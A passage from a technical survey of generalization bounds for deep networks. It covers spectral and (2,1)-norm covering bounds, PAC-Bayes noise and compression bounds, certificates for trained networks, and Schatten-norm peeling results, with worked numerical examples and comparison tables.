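If all ten layers of a network have spectral norm 2, an error of 0.01 in the first layer's output can grow to 5.12 at the network's output.

The spectral norms of the earlier layers also limit D, because the vectors that reach layer i have root-mean-square length at most B·∏_{j<i} sⱼ. The approximate network must satisfy the same limit, but Maurey's matrices may lie outside the norm ball. The usual fix is to replace each matrix on the list with an allowed matrix within ε of it, if there is one. Any allowed A within ε of the old entry is then within 2ε of the new one. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, state this as a general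 fact about covers. The fix doubles the final bound, and the published constants omit this factor.

### Dividing the error among the layers

We are free to choose the precisions εᵢ. A coarse cover in one layer makes its list shorter but leaves less room for error elsewhere. Let eᵢ = εᵢ·∏_{j>i} sⱼ be the part of the output error that comes from layer i, and require the parts to add up to ε. Substituting D and εᵢ into the one-layer result gives

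$$\ln N_i\le \frac{b_i^2\,B^2\prod_{j<i}s_j^2}{\varepsilon_i^2}\ln(2W^2)=B^2\ln(2W^2)\,\frac{\big(b_i\prod_{j\neq i}s_j\big)^2}{e_i^2}.$$

The number bᵢ determines the size of layer i's list. The spectral norms of the earlier layers limit the size of the vectors that reach layer i, and those of the later layers limit how much its error grows. Layer i's own spectral norm has no role. The ratio bᵢ/sᵢ appears in the theorem only because it is convenient to write the product over the other layers as S/sᵢ, where S = s₁⋯s_L.

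With rᵢ = bᵢ/sᵢ, the remaining problem is to minimise Σ rᵢ²/eᵢ² subject to Σ eᵢ = ε. At the minimum, moving a little error from one layer to another must not change the total, so the derivative −2rᵢ²/eᵢ³ is the same for every layer. Hence eᵢ is proportional to rᵢ^{2/3}. Writing T = Σ rⱼ^{2/3}, we get

$$e_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{r_i^{2/3}}{T},\qquad \frac{r_i^2}{e_i^2}=\frac{T^2\,r_i^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{r_i^2}{e_i^2}=\frac{T^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

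The whole network therefore satisfies

$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{B^2\ln(2W^2)\,S^2\,T^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The exponent 2/3 comes from the minimisation. The exponent 3/2 comes from the square root of T³, because Dudley's integral uses the square root of ln N. Apart from the factor B²·ln(2W²), the numerator is the square of the spectral complexity, with the limits sᵢ and bᵢ in place of the actual norms.

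The optimal division of the error matters when the layers' ratios differ. Suppose one of ten layers has ratio 1,000 and the others have ratio 1. The optimal division assigns 92% of the error to the large layer, and T^{3/2} is about 1,140. Equal shares would give 10,000.

Dropping either limit, sᵢ or bᵢ, would weaken the bound for the running example. The (2,1) norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so limiting it alone would be enough to prove a bound, but a product of ten spectral norms, equal to 1, would be replaced by a product of (2,1) norms, equal to 10²⁰. If we limited only the spectral norms to 1, each matrix could still have a (2,1) norm as large as 1,000, and the bound would be worse than the one from counting weights.

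### From the cover to the error rate

The theorem concerns the margin loss, so the cover of the networks' scores must be converted into a cover of their losses. If every score moves by at most t, the margin moves by at most 2t, since the correct score and the highest other score can move in opposite directions. The margin loss has slope 1/γ, so it changes by at most 2t/γ. A cover of the scores at precision γε/2 is therefore a cover of the losses at precision ε. Using γε/2 in place of ε multiplies ln N by 4/γ².

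The number of classes does not appear in the bound because the cover treats the score vector as a whole. Earlier proofs handled each class separately, which added a factor of the square root of the number of classes to their bounds.

We now have ln N(ε) ≤ Q/ε² with Q = 4B²·ln(2W²)·R_A²/γ². Dudley's integral bounds the Rademacher complexity as in the norm-ball example of the first section, with Q in place of R, and the uniform convergence theorem doubles the result. For a norm ball fixed in advance,

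$$\Pr[\text{error on new data}]\le\text{training margin loss}+\frac8n+48\,\ln\!\Big(\frac n2\Big)\sqrt{\ln(2W^2)}\;\frac{B\,R_A}{\gamma\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

A union bound over a grid of norms and margins then extends the result to the trained network, whatever its norms and margin. For ten layers of spectral norm 1, the grid multiplies the main term by 1.1⁹ ≈ 2.4 and doubles the constant.

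### The bound in numbers

In the running example, every layer has a (2,1) norm of 100 and a spectral norm of 1. The spectral complexity is therefore (10 × 100^{2/3})^{3/2} = 100 × 10^{3/2} ≈ 3,160. Dividing by √n gives about 14, compared with 45 from counting weights and 460,000 from the product of Frobenius norms.

With constants and logarithms included, the formula for a fixed norm ball gives about 26,000, and the fully explicit theorem gives about 400,000. We would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ training examples to bring the main term in the fixed-ball formula down to 1.

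Matrices with the same singular values can give different bounds because their (2,1) norms can differ. In the table, all ten layers have spectral norm 1 and width 1000.

| Each weight matrix | (2,1) norm | R_A/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, one nonzero row | 1 | 0.14 |
| Rank 10, ten nonzero rows | 10 | 1.4 |
| Rank 10, all rows equally long (the running example) | 100 | 14 |
| Orthogonal | 1,000 | 141 |

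The bound for orthogonal matrices is about three times the counting bound. When the spectral norms, B and γ all equal 1, the 2017 bound is below the counting bound only if the ratio of the two norms is below about W/√L, which is 316 here.

In *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022), Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani compared covering-number bounds by estimating how many training examples each would need to stop being vacuous. They trained fully connected sigmoid networks on MNIST, starting with three hidden layers of 250 units. The spectral bound needed more examples than the bounds based on the number of weights, even though some of the wider networks had about three billion weights. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani attribute this partly to the products of norms and partly to the factor 1/ε² in the log covering number, ln N, since ln N grows only with ln(1/ε)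 in a cover based on the number of weights.

Depth remains a problem even when the spectral norms are all 1. Bartlett and colleagues describe their bound as free of the number of layers, apart from logarithms and the ranges of the sum and product. Golowich and colleagues pointed out that the sum nevertheless grows with depth. With zero reference matrices, each ratio is at least 1, because the (2,1) norm is at least the Frobenius norm and the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm. Hence

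$$R_A\ge L^{3/2}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|A_i\| .$$

The proof allows each of L similar layers 1/L of the total error, which contributes a factor of L to the bound. Summing the layers' log covering numbers and taking the square root contributes another √L, so the bound grows as L^{3/2}. For n = 50,000 and unit norms, inputs and margin, L^{3/2}/√n reaches 1 at 37 layers, even if every matrix has only one nonzero row.

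Golowich and colleagues gave an example in which this growth comes from the proof rather than the networks. Each network in the example is a single ReLU unit followed by any number of layers that each multiply its output by one number. If the product of the norms is at most M, these networks compute the same functions as single units with weight vectors of length at most M, so their Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times MB/√n at any depth. The 2017 bound still grows as L^{3/2}. The product of spectral norms is harder to avoid, since the lower bounds discussed in a later section also contain it.

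### Why the second norm is not the Frobenius norm

To bound the size of the cover, the proof needs the sum of the row lengths, which is the (2,1) norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √W times the Frobenius norm, which is more familiar and is a Schatten norm. Equality holds when all the rows are equally long, as in the running example. Replacing the (2,1) norm with this upper bound leaves the result for that example at 14, but raises the result for the matrices with ten nonzero rows from 1.4 to 14.

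A better cover cannot remove the factor √W in general. Suppose a layer has W inputs and W outputs, and the training set has W examples, each with a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The outputs are then the entries of the weight matrix. Covering a Frobenius ball at half its radius takes at least 2^{W²} matrices, because the ball has W² dimensions and halving the radius divides its volume by 2^{W²}. So ln N must grow at least in proportion to W², but without the factor W the formula for ln N would grow only in proportion to W, up to a logarithm.

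Magen and Shamir showed that the difficulty goes beyond the covering method. They studied functions f(Ax), where A has Frobenius norm at most F and f is a fixed function with Lipschitz constant 1. For some choices of f, the number of examples needed for uniform convergence at precision ε grows exponentially in F²/ε². If a bound of the form F/√n held, about F²/ε² examples would be enough. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues allows activation functions this general, so it would be false if stated with Frobenius norms and no width factor.

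The 2017 bound can be improved when the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, proved a bound with Frobenius norms for the sigmoid and a smoothed version of ReLU. If the depth and spectral norms are constant and the input coordinates lie between −1 and 1, about WF²/ε² examples are enough. Converting the 2017 bound to Frobenius norms gives W²F²/ε², which is larger by a factor of W.

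Their proof uses a random approximation of the output vector that is correct on average and whose error in any single direction has a small variance. The total error over W directions can still be large, which the proof allows because each later unit depends on the error in only one direction. For a linear layer with inputs of length at most 1, about F² bits times a logarithm are enough to describe such an approximation, whatever the number of outputs.

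### Reference matrices

The cover for a layer approximates the outputs Aᵢĥᵢ₋₁. Subtracting the fixed vectors Mᵢĥᵢ₋₁ shifts the set of possible outputs without changing the number of matrices needed to cover it. The size of the cover therefore depends on the (2,1) norm of Aᵢ − Mᵢ. The product of spectral norms still contains Aᵢ itself, because Aᵢ multiplies the errors from earlier layers.

Initial weights are a natural reference because training starts from them. Standard initialisation gives a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix independent random entries with variance 1/1,000. Its rows have length about 1, so its (2,1) norm is about 1,000, while its spectral norm is about 2. Suppose training changes each of ten such matrices by a matrix with (2,1) norm 100 and leaves the spectral norms near 2. Then R_A/√n is about 72,000 with zero as the reference and about 7,200 with the initial weights. The product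 of spectral norms, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, is the same in both cases.

An untrained network shows most clearly why the bound should measure distance from the initial weights. Its weights do not depend on the training data, so its generalisation gap is small by Hoeffding's inequality. Yet *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) includes a proof that the product of its squared Frobenius norms grows at least as fast as W^{L−2}, up to logarithmic factors. A bound measured from zero therefore assigns this network a high complexity. Its spectral complexity is zero when measured from the initial weights, so the minimum of L^{3/2} no longer applies.

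*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that the distance from zero grows as √W, so using the initial weights as the reference instead can tighten norm bounds by that factor. The bounds still depend on width, and the (2,1) norm contributes to this. In an example from Daniely and Granot, a change to a matrix that has Frobenius norm 1 and is spread randomly over all the entries has a (2,1) norm of about √W.

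Magen and Shamir found that a nonzero reference also makes Frobenius distance a weaker constraint. With a single linear output, changing the reference moves the norm ball without changing its complexity. But for a general Lipschitz function of many outputs, the class of matrices within Frobenius distance 1 of a reference can fit every labelling of any number of inputs if the matrices are large enough. This holds even when the reference has a very small spectral norm.

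In this construction, the reference matrix encodes the number of the example in one half of the output, and the change to the matrix encodes the complete list of labels in the other half. The fixed function f looks up the label for that example. With m examples there are 2^m possible lists, and their codes must lie far enough apart for a Lipschitz function to distinguish them. By Maurey's lemma, this is possible only if the (2,1) norm of the changes grows at least as fast as √(m/ln m). The Frobenius norm can stay at 1, but a limit on the (2,1) norm limits how many examples the class can fit.

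For networks with one hidden layer, Lei and Xie's *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the (2,1) norm with a sum over hidden units. Each term is the distance the unit's weight vector has moved from its initial value, multiplied by the absolute values of the unit's output weights, so a unit that moves far but hardly affects the output contributes little. The bound depends only logarithmically on the width, and in their experiments it was below 1 for networks with many more weights than training examples.

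## Bounds from randomly perturbed weights, 2017 onward

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached almost the same bound as the covering proof with a shorter proof. They added random noise to the trained weights and worked out how much noise a network can tolerate before its predictions change. This amount depends on the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

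### PAC-Bayes bounds

The proof uses a type of theorem that David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It applies to a distribution over networks. Before seeing the data, we choose a distribution P over the weights, the prior. After training, we choose a second distribution Q, the posterior, in any way we like, and draw fresh weights from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

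$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{error on new data}]\le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{training error}]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P, and large when Q concentrates on weights that have low probability under P. If P gives equal probability to N networks and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln N, the same term that appears in the union bound over a finite class of N networks.

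With real-valued weights, any single network has probability zero under a smooth prior, which makes the divergence infinite. Q must therefore have some spread. Let P add independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to zero weights, and let Q add the same noise to the trained weights. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|A_i\|_F^2 ,$$

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm. More noise gives a smaller divergence, but too much noise ruins the predictions.

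The theorem covers the noisy network, while we want a bound for the trained one. Neyshabur and colleagues connect them through the margin. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise moves every score by less than γ/4 on every allowed input. Then the trained network satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{error on new data}]\le \text{share of training margins}\le\gamma\;+\;4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}} .$$

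The proof discards every noise draw that moves some score by γ/4 or more, so each remaining draw changes any margin by less than γ/2. If the trained network misclassifies an input, the noisy network's margin there is below γ/2, and if the noisy network's margin on a training example is at most γ/2, the trained network's margin there is below γ. Applying PAC-Bayes to the noisy network at threshold γ/2 therefore bounds the trained network's error. Discarding up to half of the draws raises the divergence to at most 2(KL + 1), which accounts for the larger constant.

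### How far noise moves the output

Let Uᵢ be the noise added to Aᵢ, with ‖Uᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Aᵢ‖/L. The perturbation lemma states that for every input of length at most B, the output moves by at most

$$e\,B\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|A_i\|\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|A_i\|},\qquad e\approx2.718.$$

The proof follows the error through the layers, as the covering proof does. If Δᵢ is the distance between the outputs of layer i with and without noise, then

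$$\Delta_i\le\big(\|A_i\|+\|U_i\|\big)\Delta_{i-1}+\|U_i\|\,B\prod_{j<i}\|A_j\| .$$

Since ‖Uᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Aᵢ‖/L, each layer multiplies the earlier error by at most (1 + 1/L)‖Aᵢ‖. Over L layers, the product of the (1 + 1/L) factors is less than e. In the running example, the sum of the noise matrices' spectral norms must stay below 1/(4e) ≈ 0.092, or about 0.009 per layer.

Random noise does well under this limit because it spreads over all directions. A W by W matrix of independent normal entries with standard deviation σ has a Frobenius norm of about σW, but a spectral norm of only about 2σ√W. For W = 1000 these are 1,000σ and 63σ. The proof uses the concentration inequality

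$$\Pr\big[\|U_i\|>t\big]\le 2W\,e^{-t^2/(2W\sigma^2)} .$$

With probability at least 1/2, all L noise matrices then have spectral norm at most σ√(2W ln(4LW)).

To find σ, first rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm β. Positive factors pass through a ReLU, so the outputs do not change. Inserting the limit on the noise into the perturbation lemma gives

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,L\,B\,\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{W\ln(4LW)}} .$$

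The prior cannot depend on the trained weights, but β does. The proof therefore sets σ from a fixed grid of values for β and takes a union bound over the grid, which adds only a logarithmic term to the bound. In the running example, σ is about 0.000023, less than 1% of the typical weight of 0.0032.

Substituting σ into the divergence gives the theorem. The error rate exceeds the share of training margins at or below γ by at most a constant times

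$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2\,W\ln(LW)\,\prod_i\|A_i\|^2\;\sum_i \|A_i\|_F^2/\|A_i\|^2+\ln(Ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}} .$$

The factor L² arises because noise enters every layer at once, so each layer can contribute only 1/L of the permitted change in the network's output. The factor W comes from the spectral norm of the noise. The sum adds up the layers' stable ranks.

### The tie with the covering bound

Each stable rank in the running example is 10, so without constants and logarithms the bound is 10 × √1000 × √100 / √50,000 ≈ 14, the same as the 2017 covering bound. With the constants, the PAC-Bayes bound is about 5,500, compared with about 26,000 for the covering formula on a fixed norm ball. Reducing the PAC-Bayes bound to 1 would still take more than 10¹² training examples.

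The two bounds tie in the running example because of how its weights are spread. Let rᵢ be the ratio of the (2,1) norm to the spectral norm in layer i. After removing common factors, the covering bound contains (Σrᵢ^{2/3})^{3/2} and the PAC-Bayes bound contains L·√(ΣW‖Aᵢ‖_F²/‖Aᵢ‖²). The (2,1) norm is at most √W times the Frobenius norm, with equality when all rows are equally long. The sum (Σrᵢ^{2/3})^{3/2} is at most L·√(Σrᵢ²), with equality when all layers have the same ratio. The running example meets both conditions, so the two factors are equal.

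In every other case the covering bound is smaller, up to constants and logarithms, as with the matrices with only ten nonzero rows (1.4 against 14). The covering bound also has an advantage when layers are unequal, because the PAC-Bayes proof adds the same noise to every layer.

For a short time in 2017, the covering bound used the sum of the absolute values of all entries instead of the (2,1) norm. This first version gives about 450 for the running example if every entry has the same magnitude. The bound from Neyshabur and colleagues was tighter for dense matrices like these, but they then added a note that the revised covering bound is always at least as good as theirs.

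### Unequal noise: the 2026 framework

Adding equal noise to every weight makes the bound looser than necessary when the output is sensitive to some directions in weight space but not others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, allow the noise to have any covariance and look for the one that minimises the divergence.

They first choose a sensitivity matrix G such that noise u moves no score by more than the length of Gu. They then minimise an upper bound on the divergence, which gives the covariance in closed form, up to an overall scale:

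$$R=\Big(I+\frac{16\kappa\|w\|^2}{\gamma^2}\,G^{\top}G\Big)^{-1},\qquad \kappa\approx4.05,$$

where w is the vector of all trained weights. Directions with a large effect on the output receive less noise.

The gain depends on G. The simplest choice treats all directions within a layer alike and replaces the factor W ln(LW) in the 2017 theorem with W². This removes a logarithm of the depth but loosens the bound for wide networks. Ignoring logarithms, the bound for the running example rises from 14 to about 450. The bound is looser because this choice measures the noise by its Frobenius norm, about σW per layer, instead of its spectral norm.

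A second choice of G replaces W ln(LW) by K, the number of classes. The network has only K outputs, so on any one input only K directions in a layer's weight space affect them to first order. For ten classes the formula would reduce 14 to 1.4, but the proof has gaps, so the factor K is still a heuristic estimate. The proof replaces the change in the output by its first-order Taylor approximation without bounding the remainder. It also uses one set of K directions per layer, although these directions change with the input and the same noise must be safe for all inputs.

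Yi and colleagues also cover convolutional layers, where the norms of the small kernels replace those of the full matrices. Their version for residual networks adds 1 to each spectral norm, so ten layers of spectral norm 1 contribute a factor of 1,024. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the bound explains why residual networks generalise well.

### Optimising the bound itself

The formulas above are loose because they cover every input of length B and assume that the layers' errors add up in the worst way. The PAC-Bayes theorem avoids both worst-case assumptions by using the training error of the noisy network, which can be estimated by sampling.

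In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained fully connected ReLU networks on 55,000 MNIST images, with the ten digits merged into two classes. Then they gave every weight its own noise level and ran gradient descent on the bound, adjusting the weights and noise levels together. They centred the prior on the random initial weights and chose its variance from a grid, using a union bound to account for that choice.

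For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144, compared with about 9 × 10¹⁰ from the analytic proof in the running example. The noisy network's test error was 3.4%, and the bound was 16.1%. Across six architectures, the largest with 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the 600-unit network on random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous, as it should. The bound therefore distinguishes training on true labels from training on random labels, which a bound based only on the architecture cannot do.

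The guarantee covers the randomised network, which draws new weights for each prediction, but not the more accurate original network, which had a test error of 1.8%.

Later bounds for randomised networks are much tighter. According to a comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reached a bound of about 2.3% on ten-class MNIST by 2021, against a test error of about 1.4%. A common way to shrink the divergence is to train the prior on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026, *Bound to Disagree*) used the Pérez-Ortiz code to pretrain an 18-layer residual network on 60% or 70% of its CIFAR-10 training data, and the divergence fell to about 1.6. A divergence this small means the remaining data barely changed the network, so the bound works almost like a test on held-out examples.

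### Compressing the network

Another choice of prior avoids noise altogether. Fix a code for describing networks before seeing the data, and give each network a probability that halves with every extra bit of its description. If a network has a description of C bits, then up to small constants

$$\Pr[\text{error on new data}]\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

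With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, keeping the penalty to 10 percentage points requires a description no longer than about 1,400 bits. Ten million weights at 32 bits each take 320 million bits.

In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues came near such sizes by training only a few coordinates in a low-dimensional subspace of the weights, rounding them to a few values and encoding the result. Göring and colleagues list the resulting error bounds as 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing has an error of 99%. The bounds apply to the compressed network, and Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, object that such bounds mostly reflect that network's training error.

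Lotfi's group later extended the method to the pre-training of language models. When a pre-trained model is fine-tuned on particular tasks, the code has to describe only the changes to its weights. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then trained a student to imitate it through low-rank updates to the student's weight matrices. Only 16 numbers control the update to each matrix, and each number is rounded to one of five values.

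With roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million training prompts per domain, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The guarantee covers the student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. It requires a base model that is independent of the training prompts, which outsiders can hardly check when the prompts come from public datasets.

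### Certificates for the trained network

A guarantee for a substitute network can be extended to the trained one. If the trained network f is wrong on an input, then either the substitute h is wrong there too or the two disagree. Hence

$$\Pr[f\text{ wrong}]\le\Pr[h\text{ wrong}]+\Pr[f\ne h].$$

The last term involves no labels, so we can estimate it on unlabelled examples that neither network was trained on. Bazinet and colleagues did this for a convolutional network on MNIST (0.50% test error) and the 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 (5.84% test error). They tried several substitutes and computed a recent norm-based bound for the same networks.

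| Bound | Network that it covers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, optimised noise | randomised | 16.1–22.3% (two classes) | – |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | randomised | about 2.3% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | compressed | 11.6% | 58.2% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, compressed substitute | trained | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, randomised substitute | trained | 4.83% | 28.13% |
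| Bazinet and colleagues, substitute trained on a random subset | trained | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Göring and colleagues, nearest neighbours | trained | 2.6% | 12.4% |
| Norm-based bound, computed by Bazinet and colleagues | trained | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |

The best of their substitutes is trained on a random subset of the training data, so the rest serves as an ordinary labelled test set. The bound contains no measure of the substitute's complexity.

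In October 2026, Göring and colleagues obtained the lowest CIFAR-10 bound in the table without using PAC-Bayes or any measure of the weights. They split the training data into five parts and retrained the network with one part left out. On that part, they measured how often a nearest-neighbour classifier on the last hidden layer's outputs was wrong and how often it disagreed with the retrained network. They then used unlabelled test images to measure how often the retrained and original networks disagreed. Adding these three rates, each with an allowance for sampling error, gave a bound of 12.4% for a 50-layer residual network with a test error of 4.3%. For the same architecture on CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6%, against a test error of 19.4%. The bound was much looser for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, at 95.5% against a test error of 44.6%.

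An experiment in the same work suggests one reason bounds based on weight noise are hard to tighten. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 on every weight, an 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier on its last hidden layer still reached 84%. The final linear layer was the part sensitive to the noise, so a PAC-Bayes bound for the whole network has to use noise small enough for that layer to tolerate.

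## What Schatten-norm constraints can and cannot achieve, 2017–2018

The covering and PAC-Bayes bounds grow at least as fast as L^{3/2}, and the 2015 peeling bound doubles with every layer. Golowich and colleagues worked out how much of this growth comes from the proofs. For the Frobenius norm, they reduced the factor 2^L to √L, and for a narrow class of networks they removed the dependence on depth. They also proved a lower bound that identifies factors that must appear in any bound using only the layers' Schatten norms.

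### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich and colleagues kept the layer-by-layer steps of the 2015 proof, each of which introduces a factor of 2, but applied them to an exponential.

Let M = M₁⋯M_L be the product of the limits on the layers' Frobenius norms. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\sup_f\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f(x_i)\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\sup_f\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f(x_i)\Big).$$

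Peeling still works inside the exponential. The exponential increases with its argument, so the worst case still puts all of a layer's weight into one row. The rule that removes the ReLU holds for any convex increasing function of the sum. Finally, e^{|z|} ≤ e^z + e^{−z}, so the absolute value again costs a factor of 2. But this 2 now multiplies the expected exponential, and the logarithm turns a product of L such factors into a sum. With Z = M‖Σξᵢxᵢ‖, the right-hand side is at most

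$$\frac1\lambda\ln\Big(2^L\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z}\Big)=\frac{L\ln2}{\lambda}+\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z}.$$

The mean of Z is at most MB√n. Flipping one sign changes Z by at most 2MB, so Z stays close to its mean, and the last term is at most MB√n + λM²B²n/2. The best λ is √(2L ln 2)/(MB√n). Dividing by n then gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{B\,\big(\sqrt{2L\ln 2}+1\big)\prod_{k=1}^L M_k}{\sqrt n}.$$

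The square root appears for the same reason as in Massart's lemma. The list here has 2^L items, one for each combination of signs across the layers.

For the running example, the bound without constants is √10 × 100,000 / 224 ≈ 1,400, compared with 460,000 for the 2015 bound. With constants it is about 2,100. Bringing 1,400 down to 1 would take about 10¹¹ training examples. Most of that number comes from the Frobenius norms. Ledent and colleagues point out that when the weight matrices have rank r and their nonzero singular values all equal 1, the bound requires about r^L examples, which is 10¹⁰ here.

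Using a function that grows faster than the exponential might weaken the dependence on depth further, but the proof would then have to bound the expected value of that function at Z, which Golowich and colleagues describe as difficult.

The argument also works for other norms. If the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most M_k, the factor becomes 2√(L + 1 + ln d), where d is the number of input coordinates. This version does not need the property ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so it covers other activation functions. The technique is still standard, and the survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses it to bound the complexity of ReLU networks of any width.

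### Pausing between layers

The √L factor comes partly from the proof. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) constrains the spectral norms as well as the Frobenius norms, and so replaces √L with a quantity that usually stays bounded as depth grows.

Golowich and colleagues carry all the factors of 2 down to the input, where the random quantity Z fluctuates on the scale of the full Frobenius product. Sellke pauses at intermediate layers. The output of the first d layers is at most B times the product of their spectral norms, so the complexity of this partial network fluctuates on that smaller scale. Let R(d) be the product of the first d spectral limits divided by the product of the first d Frobenius limits, with R(0) = 1. Peeling the layers between d and d′ then costs R(d)·√(d′ − d) instead of √(d′ − d). With well-chosen pauses, the total is

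$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{15\,B\prod_{k=1}^L M_k}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{d=0}^{L-1}R(d)} .$$

Each R(d) is at most 1, so the square root never exceeds √L. It comes close to √L only if nearly all the early matrices have almost equal spectral and Frobenius norms, and so are close to rank 1. In the running example R(d) = 10^{−d/2}, so the sum stays below 1.47 at any depth.

The table evaluates the bounds for the running example's matrices at several depths, without constants and logarithms.

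| Depth L | Peeling, 2015 | Peeling inside an exponential | Sellke | Covering bound, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 45 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 460,000 | 1,400 | 540 | 14 |

From seven layers on, the covering bound is the smallest, because it multiplies spectral norms, while each extra layer multiplies the Frobenius bounds by at least √10. Constants also affect the comparison. If the proof pauses at every layer, Sellke's constant falls to 5 and the ten-layer bound is about 3,300, which is larger than the 2,100 above. Sellke's bound becomes the smaller of the two at 29 layers.

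For networks whose weights stay near their initial values, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) also proves a bound on Rademacher complexity without an explicit factor of L. It is still unknown whether a similar bound holds for networks of only polylogarithmic width.

### One matrix close to rank 1

Golowich and colleagues also showed how to make the bound independent of depth for any Schatten p-norm with finite p. Their motivating example is a network with no activation functions and with diagonal weight matrices whose Frobenius norms are at most 1. Such a network computes a weighted sum of the input coordinates, where the weight on coordinate k is the product of the k-th diagonal entries of all the layers.

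If every layer divides its norm equally between two coordinates, each entry is 1/√2, and after 100 layers each of the two weights is 2^{−50}, so the network's output is almost zero. For one weight to be 1/2 after 100 layers, the entries for that coordinate must have a geometric mean of at least 0.993. Some layer therefore has an entry of at least 0.993, and its other entries have a combined Euclidean norm of at most 0.12, so that layer is nearly rank-1.

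The general theorem makes the same point about networks with activation functions and arbitrary matrices. Suppose the product of the Schatten p-norms is at most M and the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ. Then for any r up to L, we can replace one of the first r matrices by a rank-1 matrix so that, for every input of length at most B, the output moves by at most

$$B\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|\Big)\left(\frac{2p\,\ln(M/\Gamma)}{r}\right)^{1/p}.$$

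The proof uses the ratio of the Schatten p-norm to the spectral norm in each layer. This ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only for a rank-1 matrix. The product of all L ratios is at most M/Γ, so the smallest of the first r ratios is at most (M/Γ)^{1/r}. For M/Γ = 100 and r = 100, this bound is about 1.047.

If the ratio of a matrix's Schatten p-norm to its spectral norm is near 1, σ₂ must be small relative to σ₁, since σ₂^p is at most the sum of all p-th powers minus σ₁^p. With p = 2 and a ratio of 1.047, σ₂ is at most 0.31·σ₁. Keeping only the largest singular value and its two singular vectors changes the matrix by σ₂ in spectral norm. As in the covering proof, this changes the network's output by at most B times the product of the spectral norms times σ₂/σ₁.

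### From a rank-1 layer to a bound without depth

A rank-1 matrix has the form s·u·vᵀ, so the output of the remaining layers depends on the matrix's input vector h only through the number v·h. The altered network is therefore a network of at most r layers followed by a function of one variable. The Lipschitz constant of this function is at most the product of the later spectral norms.

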